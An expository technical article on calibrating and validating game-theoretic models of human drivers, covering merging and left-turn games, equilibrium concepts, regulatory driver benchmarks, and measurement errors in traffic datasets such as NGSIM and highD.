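# Validating game-theoretic models of human drivers against real traffic data

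## What driver models are for and what game theory adds

A driver model is a computable rule that takes in a traffic situation, such as the speeds and positions of the cars around a motorway on-ramp, and predicts what a human driver will do, or the probability of each possible action. Traffic engineers have long used driver models to study congestion, and developers of automated vehicles now use them to test software away from public roads. Most of these models describe one person reacting to the surroundings. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers another way to build them. A game-theoretic model treats two drivers who meet as players, and each one's best choice depends on what the other does. Whether such models predict real drivers better than simpler ones is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

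Simulated drivers are needed largely because road testing alone is not a practical way to prove that automated vehicles are safe. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that an automated vehicle would have to cover 6.62 billion test kilometres to prove, at the 5% significance level, that it is about twice as good as human drivers on German fatal-accident figures. Driving that far is not feasible, especially if the test has to be repeated after every software update. Simulation is the obvious alternative, but it requires models of the other drivers on the road.

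### Traffic to drive among, and a standard to meet

Testers use driver models for two purposes, both described in *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions* (de Roodt, 2025). A model can control the vehicles around the automated one, or it can serve as a benchmark by representing a competent human driver against whom testers judge the automated vehicle.

Simulation and benchmarking need different driver models. Simulated traffic should include the drivers found on real roads, including impatient and inattentive ones, and Wang and colleagues want it to reproduce human error as well. A benchmark driver should not have these faults. If it notices danger late, a risky vehicle passes the test, but if it is too careful, a vehicle that copies it becomes a nuisance. The two uses also need different data, because ordinary driving rarely shows how well someone can brake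 in an emergency. The developers of one Japanese reference model therefore put trained drivers through emergency-braking experiments and based its parameters on the results.

The law already uses a human driver as a benchmark for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 157, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on the motorway. Where it sets no more specific rule, it requires them to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and an annex offers driver models as guidance. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with a competent human driver again as the minimum standard, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*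 (2026) reports that the January draft used the same "competent and careful" wording. Manufacturers may not need a driver model to meet this standard. A British proposal of May 2026, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have them explain how they apply it and would allow approaches without a reference driver.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models in the annex on 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in abruptly. The events came from SHRP2, a study that put sensors and cameras in the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers. The researchers removed the human driver's braking from each recording and held the car at constant speed until the model braked. The first model braked in 34 of the events, a median of half a second later than the human,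 and crashed in three, though no human had crashed. The second model avoided every crash but braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the human, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

Three crashes is a small number, and the sample leaned towards young drivers. But that bias makes the first model look worse, because a competent and careful driver should react sooner than these people did. It is less clear how much of the second model's early braking is a fault.

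Both annex models brake when they detect danger, and neither uses game theory. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes current benchmark models as rule-based and able to handle only one to three interacting road users. Game theory has been more useful for the first job, simulating traffic, where the other cars must respond to the vehicle under test and also act in ways that require it to respond.

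### The rules simulators use

Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that the popular simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move their background vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories, which are records of a vehicle's position and speed over time. A replayed car is realistic until the vehicle under test does something the original driver never saw. The replayed car cannot react, so it continues along its recorded path even if that takes it through the vehicle under test.

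Rules at least react. The most basic are car-following rules, which set a driver's acceleration from the car ahead. The Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000, is the standard example:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap s\* grows with speed through the time gap T, and grows further if the driver is closing in. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking, and s₀ is the gap at standstill. A driver travelling at 25 m/s behind a car at the same speed, with T = 1.5 s and s₀ = 2 m, has a desired gap of 39.5 m. If the actual gap is smaller, the last term exceeds 1 and the car slows.

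Other simulators use different formulas for much the same purpose. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, defaults to the Krauss car-following model with a time gap of one second. The model limits how hard a vehicle can brake, and the limit is 4.5 m/s² for passenger cars in the SUMO documentation. Vissim uses a 1974 model by Wiedemann. According to PTV Group's *Operating principles of the car following model*, drivers in this model start to slow down when they reach their individual threshold for perceiving a slower vehicle ahead.

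Car-following models don't cover joining a lane, so simulators add a gap-acceptance rule. The driver compares the available gap with a critical gap, the smallest the driver would take, and moves if the available gap is larger. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) reviews several lane-changing models. Gipps used a decision tree that gives a yes or no. Ahmed drew critical gaps from a lognormal distribution, which can never be negative, so the result is a probability. The MOBIL model weighs the acceleration a driver would gain by changing lanes against the braking it would cause other drivers, multiplied by a "politeness factor".

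None of these models includes mutual anticipation. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, use the term "one-way interaction assumption" for the idea that the modelled driver responds to other drivers, who do not respond in turn. They find this assumption reasonable for car following, where the leader has little reason to care who is behind. It fails at an on-ramp, where the merging driver may speed up because the through driver looks likely to yield, and the through driver may refuse to yield because the merging driver looks likely to wait. Using a one-way model for each driver leaves out both expectations.

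MOBIL comes closest to a game-theoretic model, since its lane-changer works out how hard the car behind would have to brake. But that car only obeys its own car-following rule and cannot decide to close the gap. Real drivers can, although Kang and Rakha say that such competitive behaviour is rare. If most merges involve no competition, traffic data will offer few chances to test a model of it.

### A merging game

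Suppose a car on an on-ramp is running out of lane, and a through car is slightly behind it in the nearest motorway lane. The merging driver can go or wait. The through driver can yield by easing off, or hold speed. Each of these discrete driving choices is called a manoeuvre. A payoff, or utility, is the number a model assigns to an outcome to represent how much a driver wants it. The table gives made-up payoffs, with the merging driver's first.

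| | Through car yields | Through car holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging car goes** | 2, 1 | −4, −4 |
| **Merging car waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The merging driver most wants the through driver to slow down and open a gap, which is only a small inconvenience to the through driver. The through driver most wants to drive past while the merging driver waits, which is only a small inconvenience to the merging driver. If neither yields, they nearly collide. If both yield, they both lose time unnecessarily.

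A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Go/yield is one, because the merging driver would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting and the through driver from 1 to −4 by holding. Wait/hold is another, because the merging driver would drop from 1 to −4 by going and the through driver from 2 to 0 by yielding. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either driver would gain by switching alone.

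In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Let p be the probability that the merging car goes. Yielding gives the through driver an average payoff of 1·p + 0·(1 − p) = p, and holding gives −4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 6p. The through driver is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so p = 2/7. Let q be the probability that the through car yields. Going gives the merging driver an average payoff of 2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4, and waiting gives 1 − q. These must also be equal, so q = 5/7.

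This mixed equilibrium is an odd description of motorway driving. Both drivers press on in 4/49 of encounters, about 8%, and in 25/49, just over half, the merging car waits while the through car makes room for it. Each driver earns 2/7 on average, less than in whichever pure equilibrium is worse for that driver. The merging driver's probability of going, p, depends only on the *through* driver's payoffs. If the merging driver's reward for a successful merge rises from 2 to 4, p stays at 2/7, while the through driver yields less often, with q falling to 5/9. Few people would expect a driver who gains more from merging to be no more likely to go. Behavioural game theory, which alters the theory to fit how people actually choose, derives probabilities in other ways. In quantal response models, players choose better actions more often but not always, and in level-k models, they reason only a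 few steps ahead.

So far, each driver has chosen without knowing the other's choice, which makes the game simultaneous. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds. If the merging driver leads, going makes the through driver yield and gives the merging driver a payoff of 2, while waiting makes the through driver hold and gives the merging driver a payoff of 1, so the merging driver goes. If the through driver leads, the same reasoning ends in wait/hold. The leader gets the better outcome in both cases, and specifying who leads reduces the three equilibria to one prediction.

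The leader need not be physically in front. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) points out that the model requires only an order of play, in which the lane-changer decides first and the others then slow to make room or speed up to prevent the lane change. The follower in a Stackelberg game does only as well as the leader's move allows, though the paper describes the game as guaranteeing the best payoff for every player. In the example, the follower gets 1 and would have got 2 as leader. The game gives a single prediction, but the modeller must specify who leads, and swapping the leader reverses the prediction.

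### From Kita's merging game to simulators

According to Siebinga and colleagues, the first game model of merging appeared in Kita (1999), *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*. Earlier studies had looked only at how through traffic affects the merging car. Kita noticed that through cars often give way by changing lanes, so each car affects the other, and modelled the pair as a two-person game in which both drivers try to forecast each other's action. The data came from videotapes of an on-ramp. A closely related paper by Kita, *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, uses mixed strategies, the kind of randomising worked out above.

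Kita's model assumed that all drivers keep a constant speed during the merge and know everything relevant about the game. Kang and Rakha call both assumptions unrealistic. In 2007 Liu and colleagues dropped the constant-speed assumption. In their model, the merging driver wants to spend as little time as possible in the acceleration lane, subject to safety, and the through driver wants to vary speed as little as possible. They estimated the payoffs with two nested calculations. The inner one finds the Nash equilibrium for a given set of parameters, and the outer one adjusts the parameters to fit the data by least squares.

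Game-theoretic models spread from merging to lane changes in general. Talebpour and colleagues modelled both forced and optional lane changes among vehicles that exchange data. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, made the payoffs depend on how aggressive the merging driver is and studied how combinations of aggressive drivers affect traffic flow. Kang and Rakha gave the merging driver a third option, overtaking to reach the gap ahead, and had the two drivers repeat the game during the merge, with earlier rounds counting towards later ones. A one-shot game solved again at each moment can switch back and forth between decisions when the cars are close and equally fast. By then, developers of automated vehicles were also using games to control the vehicles and, with level-k drivers, to simulate traffic for testing.

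Siebinga and colleagues object to game-theoretic driver models for three reasons. They argue that game theory assumes players rationally maximise a payoff, which experiments contradict even in simple economic games; that it does not let players communicate; and that most traffic games offer only a few discrete actions, so they can predict that a driver will yield but not how hard the driver will brake. Behavioural game theory partly answers the first objection, and differential games, whose players choose continuous motion over time, partly answer the third. The second is too strong as a claim about game theory in general, since economists have studied signalling games for decades, but it is a fair criticism of the merging models above, in which a driver cannot edge towards the line to signal an intention.

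### Fitting a model and testing it

The payoffs in the merging example were made up. In a real model they depend on parameters, such as the penalty for a near-collision, and calibration means choosing those parameters so that the model reproduces observed data. Validation means testing whether the calibrated model is any good. The most useful form is a held-out test, in which researchers fit the model to some of the recorded encounters and score its predictions on the rest. The model's predictive validity is how well it predicts those held-out encounters.

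A driver model can behave unrealistically even in the conditions it was calibrated on. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published driver model on each of 3,279 recorded motorway lane changes, then ran it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. Siebinga (2024), whose thesis *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* includes the study, notes that researchers had already shown controllers using such models to be safe in simulation without validating the driver models themselves.

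Kang and Rakha calibrated and validated their merging game on recorded traffic and report correct predictions about 86% of the time. This figure means little until one knows how often the most common action occurs. If 80% of through drivers in a recording yield, a rule that always predicts yielding is right 80% of the time without any game theory. They say that in their earlier work, which used data from the morning peak, some combinations of actions were much rarer than others.

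A model also has to pass tests in the setting where people will use it. In an open-loop test, it makes predictions from recorded situations without affecting what happens next. For example, it might predict whether a driver will merge, given the actual gap and speeds at one moment on the ramp. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, so its actions change what follows. If it merges half a second before the human did, the recording no longer shows what the through driver would have done. The tester must then either model that driver too or have the through car replay its recorded path. Olleja and colleagues chose the replay, which is reasonable for testing braking but would be useless for testing yielding. Small errors that hardly matter in an open-loop score can also build up over a closed-loop run.

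Both kinds of test start from naturalistic data, recordings of ordinary traffic with no experimenter intervening. Four datasets come up again and again:

- **NGSIM** (Next Generation SIMulation) is a US government collection from the mid-2000s, filmed by cameras overlooking busy roads, and includes the on-ramp merges that Kang and Rakha used.
- **highD** contains drone recordings of German motorways, and is the source of the 3,279 lane changes.
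- **INTERACTION** has drone and fixed-camera recordings of merges, roundabouts and intersections in several countries.
- **Waymo Open Motion** consists of short scenes from American cities, captured by the sensors of Waymo's own automated cars, so one of the vehicles in each scene is the one doing the recording.

Olleja and colleagues used SHRP2 because everyday recordings contain few near-crashes. They found only one earlier assessment of the UN models, and it used highD, where drivers seldom need to act urgently.

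## Turning recorded traffic into games

A drone recording of a junction is converted into a table of vehicle positions. Each row gives a vehicle's number, the time and the vehicle's location, and each vehicle usually has 10 to 30 rows per second. The modeller has to add the players, moves and payoffs, and two modellers can easily build different games from the same recording.

In an unprotected left turn, a driver turns across oncoming traffic on a green light without an arrow. In this example, the turning car is moving at 5 m/s and is 15 m from the point where its path crosses the oncoming lane. Two oncoming cars are 48 m and 84 m from that point, both moving at 12 m/s. If nobody changes speed, the turning car reaches the crossing point in 3 seconds and the oncoming cars reach it in 4 and 7 seconds.

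### Choosing the players and the start time

The modeller first has to find encounters like this one among hours of uneventful driving. *InterHub* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal rule for the search. The rule projects every vehicle forward for 5 seconds at its current speed. Two vehicles from different lanes are in conflict if their projected paths cross and they would reach the crossing point less than 3 seconds apart. The turning car and the first oncoming car would arrive 1 second apart, so they are in conflict. The second oncoming car is 7 seconds away, beyond the 5-second projection, so it isn't in conflict with anyone yet.

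Interactions between vehicles are rare even in datasets that researchers use to study them. Jiang and colleagues searched four large collections and found that about 3% of recorded scenarios contained an interaction between two vehicles, and about 1% contained one among three or more. The average interaction lasted just over a second. Their rule also detects no conflict when a left-turning driver has already stopped in the junction to wait for a gap, because the driver's projected path has zero length and so crosses no other path.

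The next choice is who counts as a player. Jiang and colleagues link conflicts into chains, so if A conflicts with B and B with C, all three are potential players, even if A and C never meet. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) studies turning vehicles at an intersection in Waterloo, Canada, and uses the map to choose players instead. It includes every vehicle on a lane that crosses the turning car's lane, plus the vehicles directly ahead of those.

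The map rule includes the second oncoming car, which can change the game. If the turning driver lets the first car pass, the second arrives 3 seconds later, which may not leave enough time to turn. The driver would then have to wait for both cars, and a two-player game that leaves out the second would underestimate the delay.

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, build each game around one vehicle and add up to five others, nearest first. The others must be in the recording throughout, so a car that appears partway through is excluded. The game normally runs from 3 seconds before the central vehicle enters the junction until 2 seconds after it leaves. Sarkar and Czarnecki start a new game every second, each looking 5 seconds ahead.

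The start time affects how hard the prediction is. If the game begins two seconds later, a driver who has decided to wait is probably already braking, so the starting speed reveals the decision. If a new game starts every second instead, a driver who waits for 6 seconds and then turns contributes six waits and one turn, so a rule that always predicts waiting is right six times out of seven.

Those seven decisions also come from one person, so they are not independent evidence. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) extracts 819 frames of conflict between a left-turning and a through vehicle from 132 minutes of drone video, and uses 70% of the data for calibration. A test on the remaining 30% is less informative if frames from the same encounter can appear in both sets.

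### Listing actions, labelling them and assigning payoffs

In the simplest left-turn game, the turning driver can turn or wait, and the oncoming driver can hold speed or slow down. Sarkar and Czarnecki use a longer list of actions, with rules to limit each vehicle to manoeuvres that suit its task, position and speed, such as waiting for oncoming traffic, following the car ahead into the intersection or stopping for a red light. Each manoeuvre has a normal version and an aggressive one, in which acceleration or braking reaches 2 m/s².

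The recording shows a trajectory, so the analyst has to decide which manoeuvre it was. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, generate trajectories for waiting and for proceeding, then label the recorded trajectory with the manoeuvre of the one closest to it in length. In the example, turning at a steady 5 m/s covers 25 m in 5 seconds, and a typical waiting trajectory might stop after 10 m. A driver who edges forward and stops after 14 m is therefore labelled "wait", even though that driver may have been trying to turn and given up when the oncoming car kept coming.

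Every combination of actions then needs a payoff for each driver. Modellers usually build payoffs from safety and progress, sometimes adding comfort or obedience to traffic rules, and they often choose the numbers themselves. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains merging with a small matrix of illustrative values. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the designer tunes a weight between 0 and 1 that trades safety against obedience to traffic rules.

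Sarkar and Czarnecki's payoff has three parts. Progress is the length of the trajectory divided by 100 m, capped at 1. Vehicle safety rises along an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 as the smallest gap between the trajectories grows. The third part is −1 for a trajectory that fails to wait for a pedestrian with right of way and 1 otherwise, so pedestrians affect the payoffs without being players. The researchers set the weights by hand: 0.25 for progress, 0.25 for vehicle safety and 0.5 for pedestrians.

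When no pedestrian is nearby, the pedestrian part is the same for every action, so it drops out and leaves safety and progress with equal weight. The table applies this to the turning driver. The progress scores come from the distances above (25 m and 10 m), and the safety scores are made up.

| Turning driver's scores | Oncoming car holds speed | Oncoming car slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn** | safety −0.6, progress 0.25 | safety 0.75, progress 0.25 |
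| **Wait** | safety 0.8, progress 0.1 | safety 0.8, progress 0.1 |

Averaging the two scores gives waiting a payoff of 0.45 whether the oncoming car holds speed or slows. Turning has a payoff of −0.175 if the oncoming car holds speed and 0.5 if it slows, so the driver should turn only if the oncoming car is going to slow.

Turning gains only 0.15 on the progress scale, so with equal weights, waiting is better whenever turning reduces safety by more than 0.15. The gain is small largely because progress is scaled by 100 m. With 50 m, it would be twice as large.

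### What recordings leave out

Recordings don't show what road users intend, and usually don't show where they look. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian who keeps walking steadily over a crosswalk while a car turns towards it. The pedestrian may not have noticed the car, or may have noticed it and expect the driver to see that they aren't slowing and stop. The trajectory is the same in both cases. A game normally assumes that each player knows about the other, and a distracted driver or a blocked view breaks that assumption.

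The same researchers simulated pedestrians and vehicles with two game-theoretic models in which nobody was distracted. In both models, road users with right of way mostly stuck to their first choice whatever the other one did. An oncoming driver who holds their speed through a left-turn conflict may therefore be playing the game well rather than inattentive.

Traffic lights are easier to record, but some datasets omit them. Khakpour and colleagues used data without signal phases from four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of which have signals. They gave every model the movement permissions they could observe in the recordings, and they attribute part of their models' timing errors to the missing phases. The omission is serious for left turns because an oncoming car that slows may be yielding to the turning car, which is a move in the game, or its driver may have seen the light change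 to amber, which is not. The left-turn study in Florida and the Waterloo study both had signal information.

### Errors in position, speed and acceleration

Many early game models, including Kang and Rakha's merging game, rely on NGSIM data. The Federal Highway Administration's fact sheet *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) described the NGSIM datasets as the most detailed and accurate field data collected. Researchers soon found problems in the data, and the worst were in the speeds and accelerations.

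Cameras measure position, and software calculates speed from the change in position and acceleration from the change in speed. Each step magnifies small errors. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, worked out by how much. If each position has a random error with standard deviation σ, and dt is the time between frames, then

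speed error = σ / (√2 · dt), acceleration error = √6 · σ / dt²

At ten frames a second, a position error of 10 cm becomes a speed error of 0.7 m/s and an acceleration error of 24 m/s², about two and a half times gravity. These figures assume that errors in successive frames are independent. Real tracking errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, which makes the speed and acceleration errors smaller, but the NGSIM files still had large errors. In the prototype dataset, two thirds of the accelerations lay beyond ±3 m/s², as if drivers switched between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second. In the two later motorway datasets the share was about 10%, but speeds clustered around values roughly 0.7 m/s apart. Thiemann and colleagues suspected that data processing caused the clustering, since drivers do not all prefer the same few speeds.

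In the left-turn game, a speed error of 0.7 m/s in either direction could put the oncoming car's arrival anywhere between about 3.8 and 4.2 seconds. The car was due only one second after the turning car. An error this large would also make a label that depends on whether acceleration reached 2 m/s² close to meaningless.

Smoothing helps, but it can distort short events. Thiemann and colleagues averaged each value with its neighbours, using widths of 0.5 seconds for position, 1 second for speed and 4 seconds for acceleration. The events that Jiang and colleagues extracted lasted about a second on average. Averaging over several seconds makes a short, sharp brake look long and gentle, and the short brake may be what the game is meant to explain.

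Smoothing can't fix some NGSIM errors. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) lays the published tracks over the original video and finds errors at almost every shockwave, the stop-and-go waves that travel back through dense traffic. In one case, the tracking software gave a vehicle another vehicle's number after a lane change, so one of the players in a lane-changing game would switch identity partway through.

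*Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) reports that such errors significantly affect calibration, particularly for less robust models. Researchers have therefore often used cleaned versions of the data. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) uses a reconstructed version of the I-80 data and still discards the first and last 5 seconds of each trajectory set. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that cleaning or interpolating the reported data could not correct the errors.

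Newer drone data are much better, though acceleration is still the weak point. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) compares stored speeds from a Nanjing expressway with speeds recalculated from position and finds a typical difference of 0.052 m/s, or 0.4% of the median speed. For acceleration, the difference is 0.134 m/s², more than a quarter of the median absolute acceleration. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) reports average inconsistencies of 0.031 m in position and 0.016 m/s in speed.

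These checks compare columns of the same file, so a smooth track in slightly the wrong place would pass them. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) applies a stricter check to the aerial recordings it uses for comparison, measuring their error against hand-labelled distances. It also calculates the resulting error in the gap between two cars. The gap depends on both positions, so if the two position errors are independent and equally large, the error in the gap is about 1.4 times either one. Games depend heavily on gaps and relative speeds, and errors combine this way in both.

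### Wrong payoffs or wrong reasoning

Suppose the recording shows that the driver turned left and the oncoming car held its speed. Under the equal weights above, a driver who foresaw that the car would hold its speed should have waited, so the model's prediction was wrong. There are at least two ways to fix the model.

One way to explain the turn is to change the payoffs. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on progress. If the oncoming car holds its speed, turning is worth 0.25 − 0.85w and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.7w. Turning is better if w is below about 0.10, so perhaps this driver cares very little about safety.

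The other is to keep the equal weights and change the reasoning. The driver may have expected the oncoming car to slow, which would make turning worth 0.5 and waiting 0.45. A driver who judges each action only by its best possible outcome would also turn, for any w below 0.75. We cannot tell from one recorded turn whether the driver was reckless, optimistic, or unaware of the oncoming car.

Sarkar and colleagues showed the extent of this problem in a 2023 paper, using 4,396 recorded games from an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk. They looked for weights on safety and progress that would make each driver's observed action the best one under each of three theories of reasoning. In the first, drivers play a Nash equilibrium. In the second, maxmax, they judge each action by its best outcome, and in the third, maxmin, by its worst. The researchers found suitable weights for every game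 under all three theories.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the weights could differ from game to game. Waiting is usually safer and going usually makes more progress, so putting nearly all the weight on safety or on progress can explain almost any choice. The estimated weights did cluster near these extremes.

The researchers also tried a stricter form of payoff, a threshold rule under which a driver considers only safety until an action is safe enough, and then only progress. At the roundabout, this rule could explain 97% of the choices if drivers played Nash, but only 57% under either of the other theories. At the intersection, it explained 68% under Nash and 72% under the others. The data can therefore support one theory of reasoning over another, but only after the modeller has assumed a form for the payoffs.

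Sarkar and Czarnecki make a similar point in the ethics statement of their 2020 paper, where they write that a driver's choice counts as an error only relative to a particular set of payoffs. They add that someone whose livelihood depends on a car may value safe driving differently from someone who owns several. Requiring the same weights to explain many decisions by the same driver would narrow the range of possible weights, but a drone over a junction usually records each driver once, for a few seconds. Some parameters may also be unidentifiable, meaning that even plenty of data cannot determine their values.

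### Who changes speed first

Trajectories do contain evidence about one part of a game's structure: whether the drivers move simultaneously or one after the other, as in a Stackelberg game. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, published in August, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of both in 11,879 events from six datasets: INTERACTION, highD, Waymo Open Motion, inD and rounD (drone recordings of German intersections and roundabouts), and nuPlan (built for testing the planning software of automated cars).

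Li and colleagues sorted the events into following, merging and conflicting paths, counting left turns as conflicting. For merging and conflicting paths, the two vehicles had to reach the shared space within 1 second of each other. At least one vehicle also had to depart from a constant speed by clearly more than it did when no other vehicle was involved. This requirement excludes encounters in which both cars kept a steady speed, and it greatly reduces the number of events. Li and colleagues kept 765 events from INTERACTION, while Jiang and colleagues had extracted 19,420.

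They then compared each vehicle's speed with a reference speed for its route, which allows for bends and stop lines. A change begins when the two differ by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 400 milliseconds. An event is concurrent if the two vehicles' changes fall within 400 milliseconds of each other, and sequential if they are further apart. A few events were one-sided, meaning only one vehicle changed speed.

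Concurrent events made up 34% to 59% of the total and sequential events 34% to 55%, depending on the dataset and type of interaction. The table gives the figures for conflicting paths, the type most like the left turn. It omits highD because that dataset's motorways have no crossing traffic.

| Dataset | Concurrent | Sequential | One-sided | Stable order, among sequential events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
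| INTERACTION | 44% | 49% | 7% | 87% |
| inD | 46% | 50% | 3% | 85% |
| rounD | 34% | 53% | 13% | 96% |
| Waymo Open Motion | 52% | 41% | 6% | 83% |
| nuPlan | 55% | 34% | 11% | 89% |

An order is stable if it reverses at most once during the event. Across all types of interaction, more than 80% of sequential events had a stable order, which gives some support to models with a fixed leader. But using a Stackelberg game everywhere would impose an order on many events that show none. The finding also does not help predict who will lead, because the researchers identified the first mover after the fact.

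Noise and the 400-millisecond persistence requirement make it hard to time a change more finely than the 400-millisecond tolerance, so "concurrent" means only that the method could not determine who moved first. A wider tolerance would turn some sequential events into concurrent ones. In game theory, whether a game is simultaneous depends on what the players know. Two drivers who change speed a full second apart are still playing a simultaneous game if the second hadn't noticed what the first did.

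Li and colleagues also asked whether one driver's change in speed was followed by a response from the other. They report a response in about 41% of assessable directed pairs, where one vehicle is the possible cause and the other the possible responder. In the other 59%, the second vehicle had begun to change speed before the first one did. The researchers left pairs with no response out of the calculation, so the 59% does not measure how many drivers failed to react.

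The method may also automatically keep the figure below 50%, because it appears to examine each pair of vehicles in both directions. Whenever one car changes speed before the other, the "responder" in the reverse direction has already changed speed. All six datasets are below 50%, from 27% in Waymo to 48% in highD, as this reading would predict. The 41% is therefore weak evidence about how often drivers react to one another.

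About 64% of the responses came within 400 milliseconds, which is quick for a person who has to notice a small change in another car's speed and act on it. Some of these drivers were probably anticipating the other car, or reacting to something both drivers could see, such as a traffic light.

Li and colleagues state that their evidence concerns the timing of observable behaviour and does not establish what drivers know or want, or how they choose. If an oncoming driver eases off half a second after the turning car starts to move, the event is sequential, but the driver may have been responding to the turning car or may have decided several seconds earlier to let it go.

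## How a solved game gives probabilities, and why few driver models do

After choosing the players, moves, payoffs and timing, a modeller still has to solve the game, and the solution is usually one action or one trajectory for each driver. For example, the merging game from the first section has an equilibrium in which the merging car goes and the through car yields. Used as a forecast, this equilibrium gives the merging car a probability of 1 of going and 0 of waiting.

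Real drivers in the same situation do different things, so this forecast, which gives waiting a probability of 0, is wrong as soon as one of them waits. Log-likelihood sums the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to what happened, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so one such driver gives the model the worst possible score. In a simulator, the same equilibrium would make a thousand identical encounters end the same way.

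### Why driver games usually return one action

Many equilibria are pure, meaning that no player randomises. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, collected 142 two-player games that economists had run as experiments. In 82% of them, every Nash equilibrium assigned probability 0 to some action that at least one person had chosen.

Games also often have several equilibria. *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving* (Sarkar, 2022) gives an example in which a driver turning right can stop, roll slowly through or proceed, while a driver coming straight through can speed up, slow down or keep a steady speed. The turning driver stopping while the other speeds up is an equilibrium, and so is the turning driver proceeding while the other slows down. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't favour either one.

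Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing between equilibria. One, risk dominance, multiplies together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. In the merging game, the losses are 2 and 5 at go/yield and 5 and 2 at wait/hold, so both products are 10 and the rule selects neither. *Traffic jams and driver behavior archetypes* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem for large traffic systems, where equilibria may be neither unique nor meaningful.

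The mixed equilibrium does give probabilities, but each driver's depend only on the other driver's payoffs.

Few driver models give probabilities also partly because many driver games come from research on planning for automated vehicles. Sarkar notes that most planners pick the best action by optimising a combination of safety, progress and comfort, and that a game extends this idea to several road users. Solving such a game naturally gives an optimum, and a single forecast of the other car is also the easiest to plan around.

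Probabilities are hard to compute when motion is continuous. If each driver picks one of five accelerations every half second for 5 seconds, each has 5¹⁰ possible trajectories, nearly 10 million, and a pair of drivers has about 95 trillion combinations. Computing a full set of probabilities requires a payoff for every combination. Wright and Leyton-Brown left out one laboratory dataset because its games had 200 to 800 actions per player, which was already too much to compute. Models of continuous motion usually search for a best trajectory instead, which gives one trajectory rather than a probability for each.

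Researchers usually calibrate car-following models by minimising the difference between simulated and recorded gaps or speeds, which requires only a single simulated trajectory. This method can favour a trajectory that nobody drives. If half of merging drivers have travelled 90 m after 5 seconds and the other half 70 m, the forecast with the smallest squared error is 80 m.

It is unclear how many published driver games give probabilities. Elvik's review of road-user games, cited in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, covers work only up to 2014. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) sorts more recent models into Nash, Stackelberg and level-k games, but these categories describe how the modelled drivers reason, not what the models output. The claim that few models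 give probabilities is therefore inferred from the common designs, not based on a count. The problems with pure and multiple equilibria are mathematical facts, while the explanations based on planning and calibration are plausible but less well documented.

One exception is *Vehicles, Pedestrians, and E-bikes* (2024), which models junctions where vehicles may turn right on red. Turning vehicles and e-bikes choose whether to yield, and pedestrians and e-bikes going straight choose whether to cross. Each player's expected payoff includes a disturbance that only that player observes, so the model gives a probability for each choice. Most of the remedies below work similarly.

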